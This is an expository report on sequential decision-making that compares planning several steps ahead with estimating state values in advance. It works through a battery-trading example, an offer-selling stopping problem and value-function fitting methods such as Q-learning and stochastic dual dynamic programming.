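# Direct and indirect lookahead in sequential decisions: planning several steps ahead or estimating the value of a state

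## Sequential decisions and two ways to account for the future

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes a series of decisions and learns something new between decisions. Examples include ordering stock for a shop, adjusting a patient's medication, playing chess, and choosing which experiment to run next. Each decision brings an immediate reward or loss and also changes the situation the decision maker will face later. For example, a shop that sells its last coat today can't sell it tomorrow to a customer who would pay more.

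A good rule for such decisions has to weigh those later effects, and there are two broad ways to do it. In direct lookahead, the decision maker (often a computer) explicitly plans some number of steps ahead each time a decision is due, then takes the plan's first step. Indirect lookahead replaces the plan with an estimate, usually prepared in advance, of how much each position is worth. The decision maker then judges each option by its immediate reward plus the estimated worth of the position it leads to. Operations research, control engineering, reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) and game-playing programs all use both methods, under a confusing variety of names.

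### The parts of the problem

Each hour, as the price of electricity changes, the owner of a large battery connected to the grid can buy energy and store it, sell stored energy, or do nothing. The operations researcher Warren Powell uses this example in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) to set out the elements he finds in every sequential decision problem.

The *state*, written $S_t$, is everything known at time $t$ that the owner needs in order to compute rewards, constraints and what can happen next. Here it consists of two numbers, the energy in the battery $R_t$ and the current price $p_t$. The *decision* $x_t$ is the amount of energy to buy, or, if negative, to sell; the battery's capacity and its present charge limit it. *New information*, $W_{t+1}$, arrives only after the owner has decided, and in this case it is the next hour's price. The *transition function*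 produces the next state from the state, the decision and the new information. Ignoring losses, the charge becomes $R_{t+1} = R_t + x_t$ and the price becomes whatever the grid reports. The *reward* is $C(S_t, x_t) = -p_t x_t$, money out for a purchase and money in for a sale. (Powell prints it without the minus sign, which would turn every purchase into a profit.)

Powell says that modellers go wrong most consistently in defining the state, usually by counting only physical things such as the charge. If the next price depends on the last three prices, the state must include all three, because the owner needs them to work out what is likely to happen next. If the owner also has to estimate how strongly each past price matters, the state must include the current estimates and a measure of how uncertain they are. Once the state is complete, nothing further about the past would help, and much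 of what follows relies on this property.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a decision for every state. "Buy below 20, sell above 50" is a policy, and so is a program that spends a minute on calculation before it returns a number. The owner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big\{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,C\big(S_t, X^{\pi}(S_t)\big)\ \Big|\ S_0\Big\}$$

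Here $X^{\pi}(S_t)$ is the decision that policy $\pi$ gives in state $S_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways the new information might unfold. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a battery over one day, $\gamma = 1$ works. A problem with no last period normally needs $\gamma < 1$ so that the sum stays finite.

The maximum is over policies rather than individual decisions. At midnight, the owner cannot decide how much to sell at six in the evening, because the right amount depends on prices not yet known, but can choose a rule for setting that amount. In *Clearing the Jungle of Stochastic Optimization* (2014), Powell treats the need for a rule as the basic difference from planning under certainty, where a list of decisions is enough. The tutorial also allows other objectives, such as doing as well as possible in the worst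 case, but expected total reward is the usual one.

### The optimal decision

A *myopic policy* maximises the immediate reward and ignores the future. With a battery and positive prices it does something absurd: it sells all the charge at the first opportunity and never buys any, because buying only ever costs money now. The optimal policy adds to the immediate reward everything that a good owner could earn afterwards:

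$$X^{*}_t(S_t)=\arg\max_{x}\Big(C(S_t,x)+\mathbb{E}\Big\{\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big\{\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,C\big(S_{t'},X^{\pi}(S_{t'})\big)\,\Big|\,S_{t+1}\Big\}\,\Big|\,S_t,x\Big\}\Big)$$

The symbol $\arg\max$ selects the decision that makes the bracket largest, which is the optimal choice. If the owner considers selling ten units now, the first term is the money from that sale. The second term is what the owner can expect to earn afterwards. For each price the next hour might bring, the owner finds the best policy from that point to the end and works out what it would earn on average, then averages the results over those prices.

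The immediate reward takes only a multiplication to compute, so all the difficulty is in the second term. That term contains an average over every possible sequence of future prices and, inside another average, a search over every possible rule for responding to them. The page *Direct lookahead approximations (DLAs)* on Powell's website says of computing it that "we cannot come close."

There is a neater way to write the same thing. The best that the owner can earn from time $t+1$ onwards depends on the past only through the state $S_{t+1}$, because the state by definition holds everything relevant. So that quantity can have a name, the *value function* $V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})$: the expected total future reward from a state when all later decisions are optimal. Substituting it into the equation above gives the form that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, now called Bellman's equation:

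$$V_t(S_t)=\max_{x}\Big(C(S_t,x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big\{V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\,\big|\,S_t,x\big\}\Big)$$

If we know the value of each state one step later, the search over policies reduces to a one-step problem. In the last period nothing follows, so the value of a state is the best immediate reward. A computer can start there and work backwards, computing a table of values for each period until it reaches the present.

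The method is exact, but it takes too much computation for most problems of practical size. If the owner records the charge in steps of one per cent and the price at 200 levels, the table for each hour has 20,200 entries, which a computer can handle easily. If the state must hold the last three prices, the table has 808 million. In *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019), Powell put the computing time at under a minute for a state with one dimension, a week or a month for three, and up to a year or more for four. Faster machines shorten these times, but the times still grow in the same way as dimensions are added. The number of possible decisions can also grow this way, as when assigning a fleet of taxis to passengers, and so can the number of things that might happen next.

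### Two replacements for the future term

Both kinds of lookahead keep the immediate reward as it stands and put something computable in place of the rest. Indirect lookahead starts from Bellman's equation and swaps the true value function for an estimate $\bar V$:

$$X^{\text{indirect}}_t(S_t)=\arg\max_{x}\Big(C(S_t,x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big\{\bar V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\,\big|\,S_t,x\big\}\Big)$$

The estimate may be a table, a fitted formula or a neural network. For the battery, a very crude estimate values each unit of stored energy at $v$, whatever the hour or the price. The owner then maximises $-p_t x + \gamma v (R_t + x)$ by buying as much as possible whenever the price is below $\gamma v$ and selling as much as possible whenever it is above. Because this estimate reduces the whole future to a single number, it misses that the first unit in an empty battery is probably worth more than the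 last unit in a full one, and that energy stored before the evening peak is worth more than energy stored after it. A better estimate would reflect both but take more work to fit.

The formula still contains an average over next hour's price. Modellers often remove it by assigning the value to the *post-decision state*, the state just after a decision and before new information arrives. For the battery, this state consists of the new charge and the old price, which the owner can compute with certainty.

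Direct lookahead leaves the value function alone and returns to the longer equation, with a simplified future inside it:

$$X^{\text{direct}}_t(S_t)=\arg\max_{x}\Big(C(S_t,x)+\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\pi}\ \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k}\,C\big(\tilde S_{t,k},X^{\pi}(\tilde S_{t,k})\big)\ \Big|\ \tilde S_{t,1}\Big]\ \Big|\ S_t,x\Big]\Big)$$

Tildes mark quantities in the simplified version. The simplified states have two time labels, the hour $t$ at which the owner makes the plan and the number of hours $k$ into the plan. The sum stops after $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the *planning horizon*.

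In the most common version, the owner takes a price forecast at nine o'clock for the next 24 hours, treats it as certain, computes the best schedule of buying and selling, and carries out only the nine o'clock part. At ten, the owner computes a new schedule from a new forecast. Control engineers call this model predictive control. A car's navigation system uses the same method. It computes a route all the way to the destination even though events may force a change on the way, as Reyes and Powell point out in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020).

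Treating the forecast as certain is one way to simplify the problem. *Direct lookahead approximations (DLAs)* also lists using coarser time steps, holding fixed a quantity that varies, and replacing all possible futures with a small sample. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, samples futures and concentrates on the promising ones. A planner can also assume that a simple rule will make the later decisions instead of searching for good ones, which is the idea behind rollout.

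### The problem and the model of the problem

Direct lookahead involves two models, and people tend to call both of them "the model". Powell proposed separate names in the 2014 tutorial. The *base model* is the full description of the problem, used to judge policies. In practice it is usually a simulator, and sometimes the real world takes its place. The *lookahead model* is the simplified problem that a direct lookahead policy solves to make each decision.

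Confusing the lookahead model with the base model can lead someone to solve the lookahead model to optimality and conclude that the resulting policy is optimal. For example, a battery holds one unit of energy, and the price now is 32. In each of the next three hours the price will be 210 with probability one tenth and 10 otherwise, so the average is 30. Suppose first that the owner cannot recharge the battery. A lookahead model that treats the average as a certain forecast has a price of 32 now and 30 in every later hour, so its optimal solution is to sell at once. In the base model, the unit is worth 30 with one hour left. With two hours left it is worth 48, because the owner sells if the price jumps and otherwise still holds a unit worth 30. By the same reasoning, it is worth 64.2 with three hours left, just over twice what selling now brings.

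If the owner can also refill the battery from the grid at the current price, selling immediately becomes correct (68 against 66 for holding), because the owner can buy the unit back, probably at 10, and still sell it if the price jumps. The same crude forecast therefore gives a bad decision without refilling and the right one with it. A simplification does harm when the decision depends on what was left out. Only a test in the base model can show whether it does, because solving the lookahead model more precisely doesn't restore the missing part.

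### Where the names come from

"Direct lookahead" is Powell's term. The 2014 tutorial used "look-ahead policies" for the same class. By the spring of 2019, the lecture slides for Powell's Princeton course *Stochastic Optimization and Learning* had a week headed "Direct lookahead". The 2020 paper on state variables uses the term alongside "value function approximations", Powell's usual name for policies that rely on an estimated value function.

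"Indirect lookahead" is a much rarer term, but Reyes and Powell, writing for laboratory scientists, use "Indirect lookahead using a value function approximation" and "Direct lookahead" as side-by-side section headings. This report uses their label because it describes how such a policy treats the future, whereas "value function approximation" names a component that direct lookahead can also use. The policy is indirect in that its value estimates capture the future "through the state variable", as the chapter *Direct Lookahead Policies* in Powell's 2022 textbook puts it, with no plan of what will happen.

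In control theory, Bertsekas (2025) calls the indirect kind "approximation in value space with one-step lookahead" in lecture slides on reinforcement learning. This can be confusing because Reyes and Powell use "one-step lookahead" for a direct method that works out what would be learned from one more experiment before choosing it.

Powell sorts all policies into four classes, and the other two matter for later comparisons because they need little computation and are often hard to outperform. A *policy function approximation* is a fixed rule, such as "buy below one price, sell above another", with the two prices tuned in a simulator. A *cost function approximation* is a tuned one-period optimisation. For example, an airline might add slack for bad weather to an ordinary scheduling problem, then adjust the amount until the schedules work well over time.

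The four classes overlap. The crude value estimate above, $v$ per stored unit, produces exactly a buy-low, sell-high rule, and an owner could reach the same rule by adding a bonus per stored unit to a one-period optimisation. The three approaches differ in how the number is set. In the indirect approach it is an estimate of future earnings, while in the other two the owner tries different values and keeps whichever earns most. Powell claims in *A Universal Framework for Sequential Decision Problems* (2023) that the four classes and their combinations cover every method anyone has proposed or used. This is nearly true by definition, because the fixed-rule class includes any function from states to decisions, even a neural network. The classification is useful as a checklist for people who might otherwise try only the method they were taught.

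### With or without a model

Whether a method uses direct or indirect lookahead does not determine whether it is model-based or model-free, the better-known distinction in reinforcement learning. A model here describes how the next state follows from a state and a decision. Powell illustrates the difference with Q-learning, an indirect method that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of a state $s$ and a decision $a$. After each step, it computes a new estimate by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the best decision in the new state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. The new state may come from a simulator, which requires a model, or from observing a real system, which does not.

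Whether one needs a model to learn an estimate is also separate from whether one needs a model to use it. A decision maker with $Q$ values picks the decision with the largest one and needs no model to do so, even if a simulator produced the values. The battery owner, by contrast, could fit an estimate of state values from a year of records, with no theory of prices, but would need to know which state each decision leads to in order to use it. Direct lookahead always needs a lookahead model, though the planner may have learned that model from data.

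In many real problems, only part of how the state changes follows a known formula. The battery's owner can easily calculate how a decision changes the charge, but may have no formula for the price and can only read it from the grid each hour. A value attached to the post-decision state suits this case, because using it requires only the charge calculation. A direct lookahead has to plan with a price forecast, whether or not the forecast is good.

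## One selling problem solved both ways

A seller has one item and an offer of 60 for it. Three more offers will come, one at a time. Each will be 20 with probability one half, 60 with probability one quarter or 100 with probability one quarter, regardless of the offers before it. The seller must answer each offer before the next one arrives, can't go back to a refused offer, and must take the last one if the item is unsold. There is no discounting, so 60 later is as good as 60 now. Should the seller take the 60 or wait?

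Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009) traces such problems to 1875, when Arthur Cayley asked when a player drawing lottery tickets should stop. Cayley solved the case of four tickets, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, by working backwards from the last draw (Gnedin, *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, 2026). We can solve the selling problem by hand with the same method, then check every shortcut against the right answer.

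### Working backwards

Suppose the seller has refused everything so far and one offer is still to come. The seller must take it, so waiting is worth the average offer:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 20+\tfrac14\cdot 60+\tfrac14\cdot 100=50$$

With two offers to come, the seller can look at the next one and refuse it if it is below 50, because refusing is worth 50. A 20 therefore counts as 50, while the seller accepts a 60 or a 100:

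$$\tfrac12\cdot 50+\tfrac14\cdot 60+\tfrac14\cdot 100=65$$

With three to come, refusing the next offer leaves the seller with something worth 65. Now even a 60 is worth refusing:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 65+\tfrac14\cdot 65+\tfrac14\cdot 100=73.75$$

Waiting is worth 73.75 and selling brings 60, so the seller should wait. In general, if $X$ is a random offer and $A_k$ is the value of waiting when $k$ offers remain, then $A_1=\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $A_{k+1}=\mathbb{E}[\max(X,A_k)]$. This is Bellman's equation for the selling problem.

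The three numbers also determine every later decision. The seller should accept only 100 from the next buyer, 60 or 100 from the one after, and any offer from the last. Under this policy, the item sells for 100 about 53% of the time, for 60 about 28% and for 20 about 19%. So although turning down 60 today is the right decision, nearly one time in five the seller ends up with only 20.

Hill does the same calculation for a player who may roll a die up to five times and wins the number showing when the player stops. One roll is worth 3.5 on average, two are worth 4.25 and five a little over 5.1. The player should stop on a 5 or 6 in the first three rolls and on a 4 or higher in the fourth.

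### Twenty-seven paths or three numbers

A seller who uses full direct lookahead draws the whole tree of possible futures, with three branches to the next offer, nine to the one after and 27 to the last. The seller then works backward from the end of the tree. The average is 50 at each of the nine points where one offer remains, and 65 at each of the three points where two remain. A final average at the start gives 73.75, for a total of thirteen averages.

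Nine of those thirteen calculations are identical, and another three are identical to each other. Indirect lookahead avoids the repetition. A refused offer is gone and does not affect the next one, so the post-decision state is just the number of offers still to come. Its value is 50 with one offer to come, 65 with two and 73.75 with three, and the seller can compute these values with three averages before the first buyer appears. With ten offers to come, the tree would have 59,049 paths, but indirect lookahead would need only ten values.

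As with the battery, the table grows if past prices matter. If the chance of a high offer depended on the previous offer, the table would need seven entries: one for today, three for when two offers remain and three for when one remains. If the chances depended on all earlier offers, the table would need thirteen entries, one for each average in the tree, and storing values would save no calculation in this problem. The tree has 27 paths in every case.

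Both exact methods give 73.75 as the value of waiting, but the results differ when the seller simplifies. The table shows the value each simplified method gives and the resulting choice for an offer of 60. It also shows the choice if today's offer were 75, which the seller should accept.

| Method | Value of waiting | Offer of 60 | Offer of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 73.75 | wait | sell |
| Myopic | 0 | sell (wrong) | sell |
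| Plan over one future offer | 50 | sell (wrong) | sell |
| Plan over two future offers | 65 | wait | sell |
| Plan with the average offer as forecast | 50 | sell (wrong) | sell |
| Plan as if all three offers arrived together | 78.125 | wait | wait (wrong) |
| Stored estimate, 15 too low | 58.75 | sell (wrong) | sell |
| One planned step, then an estimate 15 too low | 65 | wait | sell |

### Planning over fewer offers

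The myopic seller compares 60 now with nothing now and sells, which gives up 13.75 on average. The same seller would accept 20.

Looking one offer ahead is better but still fails. The seller assumes that waiting means having to take the next offer, which is worth 50, and so sells. (Writers on optimal stopping often call this the myopic rule, even though it looks one step ahead.) Looking two offers ahead gives waiting a value of 65, and the seller waits. That value is still 8.75 too low. It leads the seller to reject 60 correctly but would also lead them to accept 70 by mistake.

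A short plan can underestimate the value of waiting but cannot overestimate it, because the seller could actually follow the plan. The seller could wait for an offer and, if it was poor, take the next one. That would earn 65 on average, so the best policy must earn at least as much. If waiting looks better than selling under a short plan, waiting is right, but if selling looks better, a longer plan might show that waiting is better. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives this result for stopping problems in general.

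The chapter also proves a condition under which looking one step ahead is enough. In a problem with a last period, the one-step rule is optimal if, once it calls for stopping, it would still do so at every later stage, whatever happened in between. The selling problem doesn't meet this condition. The one-step rule calls for accepting an offer of 60, but if the seller waited and the next offer was 20, it would call for waiting.

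One step of lookahead becomes sufficient if the seller can go back to the best offer so far, as in *Optimal Stopping* (Russo, 2023). A seller holding 60 then compares it with the average of the better of 60 and the next offer, which is $\tfrac34\cdot 60+\tfrac14\cdot 100=70$, and correctly waits. One step is enough because the best offer so far can never fall, so an offer good enough to accept today will still be good enough tomorrow.

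### Planning with the average offer

Like the battery owner, the seller can plan from a single forecast. The natural forecast here is the average, so the seller plans as though three offers of 50 were certain to come. Under this plan, waiting yields at most 50 whether the seller looks one offer ahead or three, so the seller takes the 60.

As with the battery, the forecast leaves out the freedom to wait for a better price. With two offers to come, the next one is 20 half of the time, and the seller turns it down to wait for the last offer, which is worth 50 on average. Waiting gains 30 half of the time, or 15 on average, which is the difference between the forecast's value of 50 and the value of 65 when the seller can wait.

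The loss from using this forecast depends on today's offer. If today's offer were 20, a seller using the same forecast would wait and then accept the first offer of 60 or 100. The seller would earn 72.5 on average, only 1.25 less than with the best policy. With an offer of 60 today, the seller earns 13.75 less than with the best policy.

A seller can also keep the single forecast and change the number in it. For route planning, Powell and Ghadimi (2022), in *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, suggest replacing the average travel time on each road with some percentile of it, and choosing the percentile by trials in a simulator. The 80th percentile of the offers is 100. A seller who plans as though every future offer will be 100 refuses everything else until the last offer, and earns

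$$\tfrac14\cdot 100+\tfrac3{16}\cdot 100+\tfrac9{16}\cdot 50=71.875$$

A forecast of 100 is much less accurate than a forecast of 50, but it leads to a much better decision today. However, it would also make the seller wrongly refuse 75 today, or 60 with only one offer to come. To give the right decision at every stage, the forecast would have to be 73.75, then 65, then 50, which are the stored values.

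### Planning as if all the offers came at once

Another common simplification keeps the offers random but ignores that they arrive one at a time. The seller decides today as if they would then see all three offers at once and could pick the best. Powell and Ghadimi note that this two-stage model appears in thousands of academic papers, often without any mention that the resulting policy is suboptimal.

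At least one of the three offers is 100 with probability 37/64. All three are 20 with probability 8/64, and in the remaining 19/64 of cases the best is 60. The average of the best offer is therefore

$$\frac{37\cdot 100+19\cdot 60+8\cdot 20}{64}=78.125$$

This is 4.375 more than the true value of waiting. The excess comes from two cases in which a seller who plays perfectly still does worse than one who could see every offer in advance. In the first, the seller accepts 60 from the second of the three buyers when the last would have paid 100, which accounts for 1.875 of the excess. In the second, the seller refuses 60 from the first buyer and then gets two offers of 20, which accounts for the other 2.5.

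The error does no harm at 60, since the estimated value of waiting, 78.125, and the true value, 73.75, are both higher. At 75 it leads the seller to refuse an offer that is better than waiting, at an average cost of 1.25. The two-stage plan overestimates the value of waiting because nobody could carry out that plan in real time, whereas the short plan underestimates it. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, use this kind of overestimate to put an upper limit on what any policy could earn, and they warn that the limit is often weak.

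How far off this estimate can be depends on the problem. For offers drawn independently from one distribution, Hill and Kertz found the largest possible ratio between the average best offer and what a seller following the best policy earns on average, and Kertz showed that it approaches about 1.34 as the number of offers grows, according to *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026). In the selling example the ratio is only 1.06. The estimate can be further off for buyers. Gnedin considers someone looking for a low number among $n$ draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For large $n$, the best policy gets about $2/n$ on average, while a person who saw every draw in advance would get about $1/n$. A buyer who planned as if they could see every price in advance would therefore expect to pay about half of what the best policy pays, and would turn down prices worth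 accepting.

### Using an estimate of the value

So far the stored values have been exact. In a harder problem the seller would have to estimate them, perhaps from records of past sales. Suppose the estimated value with three offers still to come is 58.75, which is 15 too low. The seller compares it with the current offer of 60 and sells, losing 13.75 on average compared with waiting.

Now suppose the same error of 15 occurs one step later. The seller estimates the value of having two offers to come as 50, when it is really 65, but plans explicitly for the next offer before using that estimate. The estimated value of waiting is then $\tfrac12\cdot 50+\tfrac14\cdot 60+\tfrac14\cdot 100=65$, and the seller correctly waits.

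The planned step cuts the error from 15 to 8.75. If the next offer is 100, the seller accepts it and never uses the estimate, so the error is zero. If the next offer is 60, the seller plans to accept it even though waiting is worth 65, so the error is 5. The full error of 15 remains only if the next offer is 20, which happens half of the time.

Planning one step ahead also leaves more room for error in the estimate. Used directly, an estimate can be up to 13.75 too low before the seller makes the wrong choice at 60. With one planned step, it can be up to 25 too low. An estimate of 35 for two offers to come is below that limit. It gives waiting a value of 57.5, so the seller wrongly takes the 60.

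An estimate 15 too high, by contrast, does no harm at an offer of 60, because the seller refuses whether waiting is valued at 88.75 or at its true 73.75. If the offer is 75, an estimate only 2 too high makes the seller wrongly refuse it. The size of an error therefore matters less than whether it changes the seller's choice. When it does, the seller loses the true difference between the two options, which is 1.25 at an offer of 75 and 13.75 at an offer of 60.

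## Estimating the value of a state in advance

The seller needed only three stored values and could compute them exactly. A large battery, a fleet of cars or a chain of reservoirs has far too many states for exact computation, so the stored values have to be estimates. Most of the work comes before the first real decision. It involves choosing which value to store and what form the estimate takes, then fitting the estimate, usually by simulating the problem many times.

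### The exact table and its limits

Backward induction, which solved the selling problem, fills a table of values from the last period to the first. For each hour, the battery's computer goes through every combination of charge and price, tries every purchase or sale, and averages the next hour's table over all possible prices.

The computer therefore runs nested loops over states, decisions and outcomes, and any of these loops can become too long. Powell (2009), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, calls these problems the three curses of dimensionality. With 101 charge levels, 200 prices and no limit on charging speed, the calculation for one hour takes about 408 million steps, which a computer handles easily. A second battery multiplies both the number of states and the number of decisions by 101, so the work grows about ten thousandfold. Twenty batteries have around $10^{40}$ combinations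 of charge, too many for any computer to list.

### Which value to store

The table above stores the value of being in each state before a decision is made, so finding the best decision requires averaging over next hour's prices for each option.

Storing the value of the post-decision state instead splits Bellman's equation into two:

$$V_t(S_t)=\max_{x}\big(C(S_t,x)+\gamma V^x_t(S^x_t)\big),\qquad V^x_t(S^x_t)=\mathbb{E}\big\{V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\,\big|\,S^x_t\big\}$$

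Here $S^x_t$ is the post-decision state. The two equations separate the decision, on the left, from the randomness, on the right. For the battery, buying ten units at 40% charge and selling ten at 60% both leave it half full, so the same average applies to both. This reduces the computation for one hour from 408 million steps to about six million.

The gain is larger when a decision has many parts, such as assigning 2,000 cars to passengers. Without the average, the decision is an ordinary optimisation problem that standard software can solve with thousands of variables if the value estimate has a suitable shape.

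Q-learning stores a value for each pair of state and decision. Written as a formula, its update after decision $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is

$$Q^{n}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q^{n-1}(s,a)+\alpha\Big(C(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{n-1}(s',a')\Big)$$

where $n$ counts the updates and the *step size* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. The battery would need about two million entries for each hour, because buying ten at 40% and selling ten at 60% now have separate entries. In return, the owner needs no model, not even for the charge. Q-learning suits a video game with eighteen possible moves, but for the fleet the number of possible decisions is astronomical.

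### The form of the estimate

A table learns each entry separately, so it learns slowly. Averaging several tables with different levels of detail can speed this up. For an electric car, the tables might give its value by street zone, by district and by city. Powell weights each level in inverse proportion to the sum of its variance and squared bias. The city-wide figure gets the most weight early on because it has the most data, but the weight shifts to the zone figures where trips are frequent. In Powell's course example, with 2,000 cars and 22,000 zones, the fleet's profit fell during training when the program used only the finest table, and using three levels gave better results.

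A formula with a few *features* needs much less data. For the battery it might be

$$\bar V(R,p)=\theta_0+\theta_1R+\theta_2R^2+\theta_3\,pR$$

where $R$ is the charge and $p$ the price. The fitting now has to find four weights instead of 20,200 entries. Such formulas are "linear" because the weights enter linearly, even though the charge appears squared. The danger is that no choice of weights may come close to the true value function.

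A piecewise-linear estimate stores a slope for each unit of charge, equal to the value of having one more unit. The slope can change wherever the data require, and optimisation software handles the estimate well if the slopes never increase. A neural network can take raw inputs, such as the pixels of a screen, and form its own features during training. But its estimate usually has an irregular shape, which makes it hard to search over decisions with many parts.

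### Fitting by simulation

Approximate value iteration simulates the problem from start to finish, over and over, and corrects an estimate at every step. In simulation $n$, the program makes the decision that looks best under the current estimates. The total it expects from that decision becomes an observation,

$$\hat v_t=\max_{x}\big(C(S_t,x)+\gamma\bar V^{\,n-1}_t(S^x_t)\big)$$

and the program uses it to correct the value of the post-decision state it came from:

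$$\bar V^{\,n}_{t-1}(S^x_{t-1})=(1-\alpha)\,\bar V^{\,n-1}_{t-1}(S^x_{t-1})+\alpha\,\hat v_t$$

Suppose a small battery can store up to four units and charge or discharge at most three an hour. Prices in different hours are independent, so the post-decision state is just the charge. The current estimates of the value of having zero to four units left after the nine o'clock decision are 0, 50, 90, 125 and 145. The battery has one unit before the decision, and the price is 30. The program buys two units, leaving three in the battery, because this gives the highest total, $-60+125=65$.

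At ten o'clock the simulated price is 80. The program sells all three units for 240, which leaves the battery empty. The current estimate for an empty battery is 0, so $\hat v=240+0=240$. With a step size of 0.2, the estimate for three units at nine o'clock becomes $0.8\cdot125+0.2\cdot240=148$.

The observation of 240 depends on another estimate, the 0 for an empty battery. If the owner could still earn 30 from later trades, the observation is 30 too low. Approximate policy iteration avoids this by holding the estimates fixed, simulating the resulting policy to the end of the day many times, and recording what it earned. Here the observation would be 270. The program then refits the estimates, which gives a new policy, and repeats the process. The observations are unbiased for the policy that produced them, but they vary more because they include all the randomness in the rest of the day.

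The better way to estimate a state's value depends on how long a decision's effects last. Powell found that correcting the estimates at each step works well for fleets, where a car soon finds its next trip. In energy storage, a decision can matter hundreds of periods later, so the program needs to simulate to the end and use the results to update its earlier estimates.

The step size affects how quickly the estimate converges. For example, a single state with a reward of 1 every period and a discount factor of 0.9 has a value of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A natural choice of step size is $\alpha=1/n$, which gives a plain average of the observations. Starting from 0, the estimate is only about 5.3 after a thousand updates and about 7.6 after a million, because the average still includes early observations based on poor estimates. A constant step of 0.1 gets within a thousandth of 10 in the first thousand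 updates, but if the rewards were noisy, it would leave the estimate fluctuating around the true value. Powell describes a rule that uses large steps while the estimate seems biased and shrinks them towards $1/n$ as the bias disappears.

Another approach works backward from the last period, as the exact method does, but computes values for only a sample of states. Durante, Nascimento and Powell (2017), in *Backward Approximate Dynamic Programming with Hidden Semi-Markov Stochastic Models in Energy Storage*, compute values for a small random sample in the last period and fit a formula to them. They then use that formula to compute values one period earlier, and so on. Each period needs only one fit because the estimate for the next period is already final.

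### Using what is known about the shape

After the update, the estimated value is 148 with three units in the battery but 145 with four. Four units must be worth at least as much as three, because the owner could always ignore the extra unit. The error arose because the program corrected the estimate for three units without updating the neighbouring estimates.

The program can correct this by using two facts about the true values. The values never fall as the charge rises (*monotonicity*), and each extra unit of charge is worth no more than the one before it (*concavity*), because the owner uses the first units at the best moments. The table shows the effect of the same observation when the program enforces each fact.

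| Units held after nine o'clock | Before | Plain table | With monotonicity | With concavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| 3 | 125 | 148 | 148 | 138 |
| 4 | 145 | 145 | 148 | 158 |

To keep the estimates monotone, meaning that a larger charge never has a lower value, the program raises the value of any larger charge that is now below the updated estimate and lowers the value of any smaller charge that is above it. Jiang, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Approximate Dynamic Programming Techniques on Benchmark Energy Storage Problems*, proved that monotonicity holds for a battery attached to a wind farm and built the correction into every update.

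To keep its estimates concave, the program works with slopes, which are the estimated values of each additional unit of charge. They start at 50, 40, 35 and 20. The program solves the ten o'clock problem once with three units and once with two, and gets 240 and 160, so the third unit was worth 80. The third slope becomes $0.8\cdot35+0.2\cdot80=44$. This is higher than the second slope of 40, so the program raises the second slope to 44 as well. This one observation changes the estimated values of three of the four charges above zero, and the estimates remain concave.

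This kind of structure makes a large practical difference. In the benchmark problems of Jiang and colleagues, plain tables learned too slowly to be useful, while tables constrained to be concave came within about 2% of the optimum. But the structure usually covers only one or two parts of the state. The program has no comparable rule for how the value changes with the weather, so it still has to learn separate slopes for each kind of day.

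### Cutting planes

If the problem is linear or convex, a program can build the value function from straight lines that it never has to correct. Suppose a reservoir operator must supply 10 units of electricity next month from stored water, new inflow, and gas at 50 a unit. The inflow will be 0 or 6 units with equal probability. The value function gives the expected cost of entering next month with $S$ units stored.

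The operator tries $S=5$. A dry month needs five units of gas, at a cost of 250, and a wet month needs none, so the average cost is 125. One more stored unit would save 50 in a dry month and nothing in a wet one, or 25 on average. This gives the line $125-25(S-5)=250-25S$. Each extra unit of water saves no more than the one before, so the true cost curve bends upwards and the line can't rise above it at any storage level. Operations researchers call such a line a *cut*. A second trial at $S=2$ gives an average cost of 250 and a saving of 50 per unit, which gives the line $350-50S$. The larger of the two lines is the exact expected cost at every storage level from 0 to 10.

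The operator gets the slopes without extra calculations because software that solves a linear program also solves a companion problem, the *dual*, whose solution gives the change in cost from one more unit of each resource. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) traces the "dual" in the method's name, *stochastic dual dynamic programming* (SDDP), to this step. Hydropower planners call the saving per unit of water the *water value*.

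With many months, SDDP alternates between two passes. The forward pass simulates the reservoir with randomly drawn inflows, using the current cuts to make decisions, and records the storage levels it reaches. The backward pass works back from the last month, adding a cut for each month at its recorded level. According to *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants* (Füllner and Rebennack, 2025), Mario Pereira and Leontina Pinto published the method in 1991 to help run Brazil's power system. An older technique also used cuts but worked through a whole scenario tree, and could handle at most four or five periods.

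The finished cuts give a decision in every state. If gas costs 40 this month, the operator should use water until four units remain, because units beyond the fourth are worth only 25 each next month, and then burn gas, because the last four are worth 50 each. A scenario tree contains decisions only for its own branches. If the actual inflow is 3, no branch matches, and the operator has to build and solve a new tree, as Powell points out.

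SDDP can use a single set of cuts per month only because it assumes that inflows in different months are independent. If a dry month makes another dry month more likely, the operator can add the previous month's inflow to the state. Another option is to sort conditions into a few categories, with known probabilities of moving from one to another, and keep a set of cuts for each. *Optimal Operation and Valuation of Electricity Storages* (2025) applies this method to batteries.

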